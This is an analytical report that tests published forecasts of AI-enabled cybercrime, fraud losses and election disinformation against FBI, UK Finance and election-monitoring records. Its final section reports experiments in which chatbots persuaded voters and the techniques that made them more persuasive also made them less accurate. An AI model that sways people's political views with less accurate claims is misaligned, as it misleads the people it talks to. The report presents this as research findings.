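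Recorded losses are far smaller than the forecast. The world economy is about 3.8 times the size of the US economy, so scaling up IC3's 2025 total by that ratio gives about $79 billion worldwide. If victims report only a tenth of their losses, the total would be $790 billion, still less than a thirteenth of the forecast. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They count direct losses, response and defence, but not indirect costs such as stolen intellectual property. For both their estimate and the forecast to be right, the costs they left out would have to be about twenty times those they counted. One of RAND's models gives $10.1 trillion, but it treats every asset, even cornfields, as exposed to cyberattack.

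Academic studies give the broad definition some support. In 2012 Ross Anderson and colleagues found that the costs of defence can far exceed what criminals earn. The network of hijacked computers behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 made its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over a billion dollars on blocking spam. But the researchers refused to add their figures into a total because they feared people would quote it without the caveats. In a 2019 update, they found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, so much of the increase came from people making more payments.

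The $10.5 trillion figure is therefore implausible. It is probably too high by a factor of ten or more for the costs that anyone has tried to measure, but no record can refute it because its largest components could be almost any size.

### Testing the ransomware component

Morgan's 2020 article also predicted that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, would cost the world $20 billion by 2021. This forecast is easier to test because Chainalysis counts ransom payments. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* puts Chainalysis's count for 2022 at $567 million, $416 million less than in 2021. Victims therefore paid about $983 million in 2021, a twentieth of the forecast.

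However, the forecast was about cost, and ransoms are only part of that. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* notes that Chainalysis's figures leave out repairs and lost productivity. The casino company MGM Resorts paid no ransom and estimated its damages at over $100 million. In 2025 an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. That is about three times the $820 million in ransoms that Chainalysis had traced for the whole year.

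So total costs could have been twenty times as high as payments. For that to be true if half of all victims paid in 2021, the average victim's costs would have had to be ten times the average ransom. Some attacks clearly cost more than that, but there is no good record of whether the average one does. The $20 billion forecast may have been too high, but payments alone cannot show that it was.

Payments and costs can move in opposite directions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that payments in 2025 were somewhat below those of 2020 and 2021, although the number of victims had risen by half in a year. One reason, according to The Record, is that only 28% of victims paid, the lowest share so far. Victims who refuse to pay still have to rebuild their systems, so costs may well have risen while payments fell. Chainalysis's count is therefore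 a good test of forecasts of criminals' income but not of forecasts of damage.

Cybersecurity Ventures predicted $6 trillion in cybercrime costs for the same year, 300 times the $20 billion forecast for ransomware. Even if the ransomware forecast were exactly right, that would be little evidence that the larger forecast was accurate.

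## Checking the forecasts of fraud losses

On 29 May 2024, Deloitte's Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI could help raise yearly US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. This is the best-known forecast of AI-enabled fraud, and it is unusually easy to check because it started from a record the FBI still publishes every year.

### How Deloitte got to $40 billion

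Deloitte started with the 26 types of crime that IC3 tracked and gave each a score for "generative AI fraud risk". It then assigned each type a yearly growth rate until 2027 under three scenarios, in which criminals' adoption of generative AI was conservative, middling ("base") or aggressive. The last step was presumably to add up the types:

losses in 2027 = sum over the 26 types of [losses in 2023 × (1 + growth rate)⁴]

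The growth rates came from past trends and the judgement of Deloitte's fraud specialists. Deloitte's article gives neither the scores nor the rates, so a reader can't tell how a high score changed a growth rate. The forecast also has no scenario in which criminals don't use AI, so even if it turns out exactly right, it can't show how much of the $40 billion is due to AI.

The headline figure of $40 billion is the highest of Deloitte's three scenarios. Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* put the conservative scenario at about $22 billion, and Richardson (2024), in *Scammers Using AI to Clone Voices, Drain Bank Accounts*, gave the base case as $30 billion. That leaves $40 billion for the aggressive scenario, which fits the end of Deloitte's article, where the figure becomes "as much as" $40 billion.

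The growth rate in the headline is slightly off too. Deloitte gave it as 32% a year, but

$12.3 billion × 1.32⁴ = $37.3 billion

and reaching $40 billion takes 34% a year. Perhaps Deloitte rounded the end value up.

A more serious problem is that people mistake the $12.3 billion for losses from AI fraud alone. In the FBI's figures, losses from the 26 types in 2023 add up to $12.35 billion, so Deloitte's starting value was everything that victims had reported under those types, with or without AI. It even included ransomware, data breaches and threats of violence, which few people would call fraud. Richardson, however, wrote that fraud *from generative AI* would rise from $12.3 billion in 2023. That can't be right, because steady growth from $12.3 billion towards $40 billion would have brought AI fraud to $22.2 billion in 2025, more than all the losses reported to IC3 that year.

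### The score after two years

Deloitte's forecast is really about total reported losses, and it has been fairly accurate so far. Growth of 32% a year gives $16.2 billion for 2024 and $21.4 billion for 2025. IC3 recorded $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion, so the projected figures were 2% too low for 2024 and 3% too high for 2025.

The three scenarios can be compared in the same way, assuming that each grows at a constant rate.

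| Scenario | Forecast for 2027 | Growth a year | Implied losses in 2025 | Error against $20.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $22 billion | 16% | $16.5 billion | −21% |
| Base | $30 billion | 25% | $19.2 billion | −8% |
| Aggressive | $40 billion | 34% | $22.2 billion | +6% |

Recorded losses are between the base and aggressive scenarios. The conservative scenario is almost certainly too low, since losses in 2025 were already within about 5% of its figure for 2027.

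Losses grew by 26% in 2025 and would have to grow by about 38% a year in 2026 and 2027 to reach $40 billion. If they grew by 26% in both years, they would reach $33 billion, and the $40 billion headline forecast would be about 21% too high and the base case about 9% too low. Growth of 38% is possible, since losses rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, but they haven't risen that fast since.

Deloitte did not state a resolution criterion, and the result depends somewhat on which record is used. The 26 types added up to $20.3 billion in 2025, a little less than the FBI's overall total. This sum is the closest match to Deloitte's starting value, and the aggressive path is 9% too high against it, compared with 6% against the overall total. The FBI also publishes a narrower total for "cyber-enabled fraud", which was $17.7 billion in 2025. This total fits a literal reading of "fraud losses", and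 losses would need to grow by 50% a year from it to reach $40 billion. But using it would be unfair to Deloitte, because Deloitte's starting value included other crimes.

"By 2027" is also vague, but the forecast covers four years of growth from 2023, which suggests it means the total for calendar year 2027. The FBI will probably publish that total in spring 2028, since Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reported the 2025 total on 7 April 2026. The 2026 total should allow an earlier check in spring 2027. It would have to be around $28–30 billion to match Deloitte's headline path, whereas another year of 26% growth would give about $26 billion.

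### What the trend predicted without AI

A forecaster in early 2024 who knew nothing about AI could have extended the trend in IC3's totals. The least arbitrary period for measuring that trend is probably four years, the length of the forecast. Reported losses rose from about $3.5 billion in 2019 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or 37% a year. Four more years at that rate would give about $45 billion in 2027, more than Deloitte's most aggressive scenario for AI.

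The table shows how other choices would have done.

| Forecast made from data up to 2023 | Yearly growth | 2025 | Error | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 2019–2023 | $2.25 billion | $17.0 billion | −19% | $21.5 billion |
| Growth rate, 2022–2023 | 21% | $18.4 billion | −12% | $27 billion |
| Growth rate, 2021–2023 | 35% | $22.6 billion | +8% | $41 billion |
| Growth rate, 2019–2023 | 37% | $23.6 billion | +13% | $45 billion |
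| Growth rate, 2020–2023 | 44% | $25.9 billion | +24% | $54 billion |
| Deloitte, aggressive | 34% | $22.2 billion | +6% | $40 billion |

Deloitte's headline path has been more accurate than any of these trends, so its analysts may have improved the forecast by expecting growth to slow. But two years is a short test, and the advantage over the 2021–2023 trend is small.

In all three of Deloitte's scenarios, fraud losses grow more slowly than they did over the previous four years, most of which came before ChatGPT. If losses do reach $40 billion, that will not be evidence that AI sped up their growth, although people usually cite the figure as a warning that AI will do so.

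The trend also doesn't rule out a contribution from AI. Yearly growth in reported losses fell from 64% in 2021 to 21% in 2023, then rose to 33% in 2024 and slowed to 26% in 2025. Without AI, it might have kept falling after 2023. Cryptocurrency could also explain the rebound, since more than half of the losses reported in 2025 came from complaints that mentioned it. The totals are consistent with either explanation or both.

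### Errors that cancelled out

A total can look right because errors in its parts cancel, but Deloitte also published a figure for one part that can be checked separately. In the aggressive scenario, losses from "generative AI email fraud" could reach about $11.5 billion by 2027. Deloitte introduced this estimate with the FBI's figures for business email compromise, an area it thought especially vulnerable because AI lets criminals target many victims at once with the same or fewer resources.

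Reported losses show little sign of this so far. Losses from business email compromise, with or without AI, were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025, a rise of about 3% in two years. To reach $11.5 billion by 2027, they would have to nearly double in both 2026 and 2027. Deloitte may have meant to include phishing, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. Reported phishing losses rose more than tenfold from 2023 to 2025, but only to $216 million, so including them barely changes the comparison.

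If "email fraud" means business email compromise, we can split Deloitte's aggressive scenario in two and check each part, again assuming constant growth rates.

| Part of the forecast | 2023 | Forecast for 2027 | Implied for 2025 | Recorded in 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $2.9 billion | $11.5 billion | $5.8 billion | $3.0 billion | +91% |
| All other types | $9.4 billion | $28.5 billion | $16.4 billion | $17.2 billion | −5% |

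The forecast for email fraud was almost twice the actual losses, while the forecast for all other fraud was a little low. The forecast of total losses looks accurate partly because these errors offset each other. Someone who relied on that apparent accuracy to decide how much to spend on email security would have been badly misled.

Most of the growth in fraud losses between 2023 and 2025 came from investment scams and fake technical support. Losses from investment scams rose from $4.6 billion to $8.6 billion, which was about half of the increase across all types of fraud. Losses from fake technical support rose by $1.2 billion, and those from business email compromise rose by $0.1 billion.

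Cryptocurrency scams made up $7.2 billion of the 2025 investment losses. According to the FBI, the scammers are largely organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to do the work. The FBI also writes that investment scammers often use AI to hold more conversations at once. But the groups in Southeast Asia also have a large supply of forced labour, so it isn't obvious how much less they would steal without AI.

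### What the FBI's AI label counts

The FBI first used its AI label in 2025, applying it to complaints with $893 million of losses, about 4% of the total. The label is broad because it covers any complaint that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence".

The label misses every case in which nobody mentioned AI. A victim may notice that a video of a celebrity looks odd, but has no way to tell that a chatbot wrote the scammer's messages. Victims are even less likely to know if the criminals used AI to choose targets or translate a script. The size of the undercount depends on how often victims recognise AI, which nobody has measured. If labelled losses were a quarter of the losses involving AI, then AI would have played a part in $3.6 billion of losses, or 17% of all losses. If they were a tenth, the figure would be $8.9 billion, or 43%.

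The label can also overcount AI-enabled fraud. If a fake investment site promises that its "AI trading system" will double customers' money, a victim's complaint would probably mention AI and so qualify for the label, even if the criminals ran the scam by hand. Investment scams account for 71% of the labelled losses, so a modest number of such cases could inflate the total considerably. SecureWorld (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The true figure is probably higher, because AI text is hard for victims to spot, but the possible overcounting means that $893 million is not a certain minimum.

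For business email compromise, the AI-related label covers 135 complaints and $30 million, about 1% of losses from that crime. The same problems apply here, and staff who receive a well-written email have little reason to suspect AI. Even if the label missed 90% of AI-related losses, the true figure would be about $300 million, whereas Deloitte's aggressive scenario for the same kind of fraud implied billions by 2025.

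A labelled loss also need not be one that AI caused, since the victim might have paid after an ordinary email or phone call.

IC3's AI label will be hard to use for checking forecasts over the next few years. If victims become more likely to mention AI as they hear more about it, labelled losses will rise even if criminals use AI no more than before. A forecast that AI-related losses reported to IC3 will double by 2027 could come true because of this change in reporting.

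### Losses in Britain

If AI were the main reason for the growth in American losses, losses should also have risen steeply in other countries, where criminals have access to much the same AI tools. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which gives losses that banks and card companies confirmed, shows no such rise in Britain.

| Year | US losses reported to IC3 | UK losses recorded by UK Finance |
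|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | £1.20 billion |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | £1.31 billion |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | £1.21 billion |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | £1.17 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | £1.23 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | £1.28 billion |

Over five years, American losses grew fivefold, while British losses grew by 6%. Applying Deloitte's growth rates to Britain in 2023 would have given £1.56 billion for 2025 even in the conservative scenario, which was 22% too high. The aggressive scenario would have been about 65% too high. A forecast of no change would have been 9% too low.

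Some of this gap arises because IC3 also covers crimes such as ransomware, whereas UK Finance covers only payment fraud. British banks also prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, in which a criminal makes the payment without the account holder's permission. That was 11% more than the year before, while losses from such fraud fell by 5%. The British figures make it hard to argue that access to generative AI is enough to make losses grow by 30% a year. They don't show that AI has no effect on fraud, because it could have helped criminals make more attempts while improved defences kept losses from rising.

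The types of fraud that grew in Britain are similar to those that grew in the US. UK Finance divides authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending money, into two groups. In one, the victim means to pay a real person or organisation, but the criminal diverts the money. This group includes impersonation of bosses, banks and the police, to which voice cloning and deepfake video seem best suited. In the other, the victim means to pay the criminal, for instance to buy an investment that doesn't exist.

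Losses from diverted payments fell. "CEO fraud", in which a criminal poses as the victim's boss, cost £5.6 million in 2025, the least since 2021, and impersonation of banks or police cost £55.5 million, the least since 2020. But losses in the second group rose by 35% to £437 million, and investment scams reached a record £221.5 million. The frauds people most often use to illustrate the danger of deepfakes have not driven the increase, as with business email compromise in America.

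One reason may be that banks have better tools against diverted payments, such as checking whether the name on the receiving account matches the person the customer means to pay. This check doesn't help when the customer has already decided to trust the criminal. So CEO fraud could fall even if AI makes each attempt more convincing.

British fraud losses have recently started to rise faster. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that total losses in the first half of 2026 were 8% higher than a year earlier. Losses from authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by 22% and the number of cases by 25%. If total losses rise by 8% over the whole year, they will reach about £1.38 billion, the highest since comparable figures began in 2020.

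City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* linked the 2025 rise in APP losses to AI. Its evidence was that two-thirds of the cases began online, but online scams were common long before generative AI. AI may well be contributing, but UK Finance's breakdowns by scam type, payment type and channel can't show how much.

Delays in recording losses also make the forecasts harder to check. UK Finance counts a loss when someone confirms the fraud, and victims of investment or romance scams may take years to realise what happened. Some losses recorded in 2025 therefore came from scams that began well before then, perhaps before the criminals had useful AI tools. If AI made these scams much more effective in 2025, part of the effect would appear only in later figures.

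### Three other forecasts

| Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester: deepfake scams cost more than $250 million | 2020 | Due date passed, no adequate record, probably far too high |
| Deloitte: US losses from APP fraud reach $14.9 billion, or $18.2 billion in an aggressive scenario | 2028 | Open |
| Deloitte: synthetic identity fraud costs financial institutions $23 billion | 2030 | Open |

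The research firm Forrester made the earliest of these forecasts in its *Predictions 2020*, which stated that the costs of deepfake scams "will exceed $250 million in 2020". Nextgov's *2020 is the Year Data Gets Weaponized* reported the forecast in October 2019. The only case that Forrester described was a theft of $243,000 from a German energy company, which it called possibly the first of its kind. Reaching $250 million would have taken more than a thousand thefts of that size in one year.

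Nobody recorded deepfake losses in 2020, so Forrester's forecast can't be checked directly, but later figures suggest it was much too high. The forecast equals 6% of all losses reported to IC3 in 2020. The FBI labelled a smaller share AI-related in 2025, even though the tools were far better by then and the label covered much more than deepfakes. The 2025 total included $30 million in losses from business email compromise and about $5 million from "distress" scams, in which a criminal imitates a relative in trouble. These two crimes are the most similar to the German case, and their combined losses were about a seventh of Forrester's figure.

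Forrester did not limit its forecast to the US, "costs" could include more than stolen money, and many companies don't disclose such losses. But for the forecast to be correct, these factors would have to account for a very large gap at a time when deepfake fraud was rare.

Deloitte's forecast for 2028 has a better basis. Deloitte selected the 20 of the FTC's 48 fraud categories that it considered most vulnerable to authorised push payment fraud, and estimated that Americans lost $8.3 billion to it in 2024. Its baseline forecast of $14.9 billion requires losses to grow by 16% a year, and its aggressive scenario, in which AI-driven scams outpace society's defences, requires 22%.

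As with the $40 billion forecast, even the aggressive scenario, which has the most AI-driven fraud, has losses growing far more slowly than in the past. Deloitte estimated that APP losses from investment scams had grown more than 14-fold since 2020, to $4.6 billion, and that those from impostor scams had risen from $960 million to $2.5 billion. Together, these losses grew by more than 50% a year. At that pace they would reach about $39 billion in 2028, over twice the aggressive scenario's figure for all APP fraud. A trend measured during a surge like this is a poor guide to the next four years, so Deloitte was probably right not to extend it.

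Early figures point towards the higher scenario. The FTC's total for investment scams was $5.7 billion in 2024, according to a CNBC article that Deloitte cited, and the FTC's testimony implies more than $7 billion for 2025, a rise of at least 23% in the forecast's first year. But Deloitte expected investment scams to provide most of the growth, so they should be rising faster than the total. A proper check is harder because the FTC doesn't publish a figure for APP fraud, so it would mean repeating Deloitte's choice of categories and its estimate of how much of each was APP fraud.

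No suitable record seems to exist for checking the remaining forecast, which covers synthetic identity fraud. A synthetic identity is a made-up person, often with some real details, whose name a criminal uses to open accounts or borrow money. Satish Lalchand of Deloitte, quoted by Equipment Finance News, said that this fraud could cost financial institutions $23 billion by 2030, up from an estimated $6 billion a year. A lender may never learn that the borrower didn't exist and may record the loss as an ordinary unpaid loan. IC3 can't supply the missing figures, because the losses fall on lenders and there is no real borrower to file a complaint. Unless lenders start to separate these losses from other bad debts, people in 2030 will have to compare Deloitte's forecast with another estimate.

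## Checking the forecasts of AI disinformation

Forecasters of AI disinformation mostly predict proxies, such as how many people will see a fake or how often propagandists will use AI. No agency can publish a yearly total of votes changed by disinformation, because hardly anyone learns that a fake video changed their vote. Fraud is easier to count because people who lose money to a scammer usually find out, and some of them complain to the FBI.

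### A bet for a cocktail

In June 2018 Rebecca Crootof, a legal researcher at Yale, bet that a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign somewhere in the world before the end of the year. Political Wire's *Will deepfakes disrupt the midterm elections* (2018) quotes Wired's account of the terms, under which Crootof would win a Manhattan cocktail if the video got more than two million views before someone debunked it. The bet was still open on 3 November, three days before the US midterms. No known deepfake met the terms by the end of the year, so Crootof appears to have lost.

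This bet is much easier to check than most forecasts by consultancies because it had a deadline and a threshold, and social media platforms display view counts. The high threshold makes a worldwide search for a deepfake feasible, since few videos reach two million people without a journalist noticing. Unlike the author of a press release, two people on opposite sides of a bet also have a reason to agree on the rules beforehand.

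The terms still had gaps. Someone would have had to know how many views a fake had when it was debunked, and "roiled" is a matter of opinion. The terms also excluded fakes that were never exposed, which would have been the most successful kind.

Crootof's loss is also weak evidence about whether people were right to worry, because one outcome can't test a probability. Views are only a proxy for harm, since two million people can watch a fake without changing their votes, and a fake that reaches 50,000 people in a close district could matter a great deal.

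### Daily attacks by mid-2024

The most mathematical forecast of AI disinformation came from three researchers at George Washington University. Johnson, Sear and Illari (2024), in *Controlling bad-actor-artificial intelligence activity at scale across online battlefields*, predicted that "bad-actor-AI activity" would become a daily event by mid-2024, ahead of the US election. Their formula gives the time between one successful attack and the next:

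τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−β)

Here τ₁ is the first gap between attacks, τₙ is the nth gap, and β measures how quickly attackers speed up. The formula draws on the Red Queen hypothesis from evolutionary biology, in which competitors must keep adapting just to hold their position. Johnson and colleagues assume that attackers adapt faster than defenders, so the attackers' advantage after n successes grows roughly as n^β. If the rate of attacks is proportional to that advantage, the gaps shrink as n^(−β).

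There was no reliable record of AI attacks from which to estimate τ₁ and β, so the researchers borrowed both from older kinds of attack. They put the first gap at 100 days, which also happened to be roughly the time between ChatGPT's launch and the next wave of similar tools. For β, the paper prints "log β ≈ 2". Read literally, this makes β about 100, and the second gap would last far less than a billionth of a second. The authors probably meant that β itself is about 2. The tenth gap is then one day:

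100 × 10^(−2) = 1

The first ten gaps add up to about 155 days, but the paper doesn't give the date from which to count them. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would put daily attacks in early May 2023, before the researchers had published any forecast. Their August 2023 preprint, *Controlling bad-actor-AI activity at scale across online battlefields*, used the same two inputs and predicted daily attacks by early 2024. The journal version, published on 23 January 2024, moved the date to the middle of that year. Neither version explains why the date moved while the inputs stayed the same. Adding 155 days to each publication date gives about January and late June 2024, so the researchers may have counted from publication each time, but this is a guess.

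The result is also very sensitive to β, as the table shows for a first gap of 100 days.

| β | Gap that lasts one day | Time until then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000th | 54 years |
| 1 | 100th | 519 days |
| 2 | 10th | 155 days |

A good estimate of β is therefore essential. According to GW Today's *Malicious AI Activity Likely to Escalate into Daily Occurrence in 2024* (2024), the researchers used two older series, automated algorithm attacks on US financial markets in 2008 and Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure in 2013. Propaganda may not follow the same pattern. Propagandists probably learn more slowly than hackers, because a hacker who breaks into a network knows at once that the method worked and can repeat it, while a propagandist often can't tell whether people noticed a message and believed it. The formula also requires β to be above zero, so it can only describe attacks that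 speed up, not a campaign that fades or one that platforms shut down.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledged much of this, calling their estimates "obviously crude" and their predictions "strictly speaking speculative". They suggested updating the inputs as real attacks occurred.

The forecast almost certainly came true, but only because it required so little. In the paper, an online community counts as a bad actor if at least two of its 20 latest posts contain hate speech, extreme nationalism or similar material. Together, these communities and those they link to have more than a billion members. The paper doesn't specify what counts as "activity", so one AI-written post a day anywhere among the bad actors might be enough.

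On that reading, the forecast had probably come true before the journal published it. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DCWeekly.org, a site in a Russian-backed propaganda network. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* describes a later study of nearly 23,000 of the site's articles, from before and after its operators started using AI. The study found that the site's output doubled and its articles stayed as persuasive. At that volume, the site was probably publishing AI-assisted propaganda every day in 2023.

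In July 2024, US authorities exposed a network of nearly 1,000 fake accounts on X that Russian intelligence ran with a custom AI tool called Meliorator, according to *AI-driven disinformation*, a paper on policy responses. The accounts had realistic profile pictures, political views and life stories.

None of this shows how many people the propaganda influenced. Doppelganger, another Russian campaign, experimented with AI while running fake news sites. Meta called it the largest and most persistent covert Russian operation since 2017, but CyberScoop reports that Meta's analysts did not see real users sharing its sites much on Meta's platforms. Johnson and colleagues' forecast would be equally correct whether the AI disinformation swung an election or nobody read it. For example, 1,000 fake accounts that follow only one another and each post ten times a day would produce 10,000 pieces of AI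 disinformation daily without reaching any readers.

### What people counted in the 2024 elections

By January 2024, the warnings had become broader and harder to check. The World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, and wrote that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". Unlike Crootof, the Forum did not specify an event that would have proved it wrong.

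*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known attempt to compare such warnings with what happened. In it, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED's tracker of AI use in elections around the world. They had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were partly checking their own forecast.

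Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. In these, candidates and their supporters mostly used AI to improve campaign material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a voice clone to talk to voters. The deceptive share depends somewhat on definitions. Kapoor and Narayanan counted a chatbot's wrong answer to a voter's question as non-deceptive because nobody meant to mislead, but the voter was still misinformed. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and leaving those out lowers the share from 50% to 47%.

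Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Their examples include the robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message. This is a good argument that AI wasn't necessary for these fakes, but it doesn't show that all of them would have been made without it. Someone who makes a fake in five minutes with a free tool might never have bothered to hire an actor. At a few hundred dollars each, a thousand fakes would also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

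VICE's *Did AI deepfakes change the 2024 US election* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the 2024 European elections. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, collected false claims about the US election, whether or not they involved AI. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, kept a list of election deepfakes worldwide.

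| Who counted | What they counted | Result | What they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | Known uses of AI in elections worldwide | 78 | Cases that nobody reported |
| German Marshall Fund | Election deepfakes since September 2023 | 133 | Cases that nobody reported |
| Alan Turing Institute | AI items that went viral in UK, French and EU elections | 27 | Many small items, private messages |
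| News Literacy Project | False claims about the US election | Roughly 6% involved AI | AI text that looked human |

Like the FBI's AI label, these counts miss AI use that nobody recognised, so they are least likely to include the most convincing fakes. They also sometimes include content made without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan found that one video in WIRED's tracker used a hired actor.

The News Literacy Project's figure of 6% is the most informative of the four because it gives AI's share of the false claims the project found. A count of 78 or 27 could be a large or a small part of all election misinformation, but 6% means that false claims without AI were about 16 times as common as those with it. The project found "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. Some of this gap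 may exist because cheap fakes are easier to expose, since a fact-checker can often find the original footage. But for the true AI share to be half, the project would have had to miss about 15 AI fakes for each one it found, while missing nothing else.

AI's share of false items can differ from its share of influence. If one AI video gets ten million views and 16 false posts made without AI get a thousand each, AI accounts for 6% of the items and nearly all of the views.

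### Canada in 2025 and the US midterms in 2026

In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), Livernoche and colleagues measured both how common deepfakes were and how many views they received. They ran detection software on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit instead of relying on journalists to spot fakes. The software flagged 5.86% of election-related images as fake. Most of those were harmless or unrelated to politics, and the harmful ones received 0.12% of all views on X.

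As with AI-written articles, the 5.86% figure depends on the detector's error rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of real images, those errors would account for most of the figure. The share of views is a better guide to harm, and it would have to be many times higher than estimated for harmful deepfakes to make up much of what people saw on X. But the study left out private messages and video platforms such as TikTok, where deepfakes could have spread differently.

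American campaigns spent far more on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms than in the 2024 elections. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) put the spending at $137 million by mid-October. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the project had identified 220 of these ads in 34 states. It also reports that the project identified less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 campaign, which makes the increase more than 2,700-fold.

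This increase overstates the growth in political consultants' use of AI. In a survey that Greenwood cites, the share who used AI at work every week rose from 59% to 83% in a year. The biggest change was probably that campaigns became willing to show AI images to voters. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* describes how worried institutions were before the 2024 vote. A later PolitiFact article cites a November 2025 study that found campaigns had held back because they feared a backlash from the media and the public.

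The project explained its method in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Its staff followed news reports about AI ads, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and watched for AI visuals in the ads they already tracked. They had found 33 ads by May and 164 by early September. The project calls its total an undercount, since no federal rule makes advertisers disclose AI and only 27% of the 220 ads had a disclaimer. However, the $137 million is what advertisers spent to show the ads, not what they spent on AI, and it includes the full spending on an ad even if AI only enhanced part of it. For comparison, advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October.

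Spending on AI ads is also a poor proxy for disinformation, because many of these ads don't try to deceive anyone. Others are hard to classify. In the Texas Senate race, some clips appeared to show the candidate James Talarico reading out his posts on X. PolitiFact found that the posts were real but the clips were fake, so a voter who believed the clips would still have been right about what he had written.

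Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' impact was yet to be seen. The election results can't show whether the ads changed any votes. Campaigns buy more ads in close races, so comparing places with many AI ads to places with few would mix up the effect of the ads with the reasons for buying them. A good test would randomly assign voters to see an AI ad, an ordinary ad with the same message, or neither. Comparing the first two groups would show what AI added. No such test of the 2026 ads seems to be public.

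The available evidence that the ads failed is mostly indirect. In a poll that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to fake a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that the Texas Republican Ken Paxton had perhaps taken an unnecessary risk by using AI where plain quotations would have been enough. But people can disapprove of an ad and still be influenced by it.

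FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates about another possibility. Campaigns may make these ads to go viral among influencers who already support the candidate, and so raise money and gain followers. If so, an ad could succeed without persuading any undecided voters.

### What it means that nobody saw an effect

Eric Wengrowski, whose company sells watermarks for AI content, said in Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024) that there is no very good way of measuring the impact of deepfakes. He has a commercial interest in people worrying about them, but some arithmetic supports him. The share of votes that a campaign moves is

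share moved = share of voters reached × share of those who change their vote

Suppose AI disinformation reaches 10% of voters and 1% of those switch to the other side. That would move 0.1% of all votes and change the margin by 0.2 percentage points. Polls are often wrong by far more than that, so nobody could detect the effect in the results, but it could decide a very close election.

The quiet elections of 2024 are therefore good evidence against forecasts that AI would overwhelm elections, but weak evidence against a small effect like this one. If someone thought there was a 50% chance of such an effect, and it had a 5% chance of being noticed, then seeing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 49%. If they instead thought there was a 50% chance of a huge effect, with a 90% chance of being noticed, seeing nothing should lower their estimate to about 9%.

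Precautions could also explain why so little happened. Before the 2024 vote, sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections and a federal agency advised election officials on dealing with fabricated information, according to PolitiFact. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind the Biden robocall $6 million. Perhaps the warnings were accurate and people acted on them in time. But any failed forecast of harm could be defended this way, so the explanation needs separate evidence, such as deceptive deepfakes being more common in states without these laws.

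Experiments avoid the problem of invisible effects because researchers can compare people who saw AI propaganda with people who didn't. Stanford HAI's *AI Generated Propaganda* (2024) describes one with GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic of some existing propaganda, dropped any whose length differed too much from the human-written ones, and tested how persuasive both kinds were. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with about 44% of those who read GPT-3's articles and 47% of those who read the originals. The AI propaganda clearly worked, but it was slightly less persuasive than the human propaganda. Its advantage for a propagandist was cheaper articles, much like those that DCWeekly later used to double its output.

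More recent experiments used chatbots that argue back. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 election. One that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of traditional ads in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland the effects were around ten points. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the techniques that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

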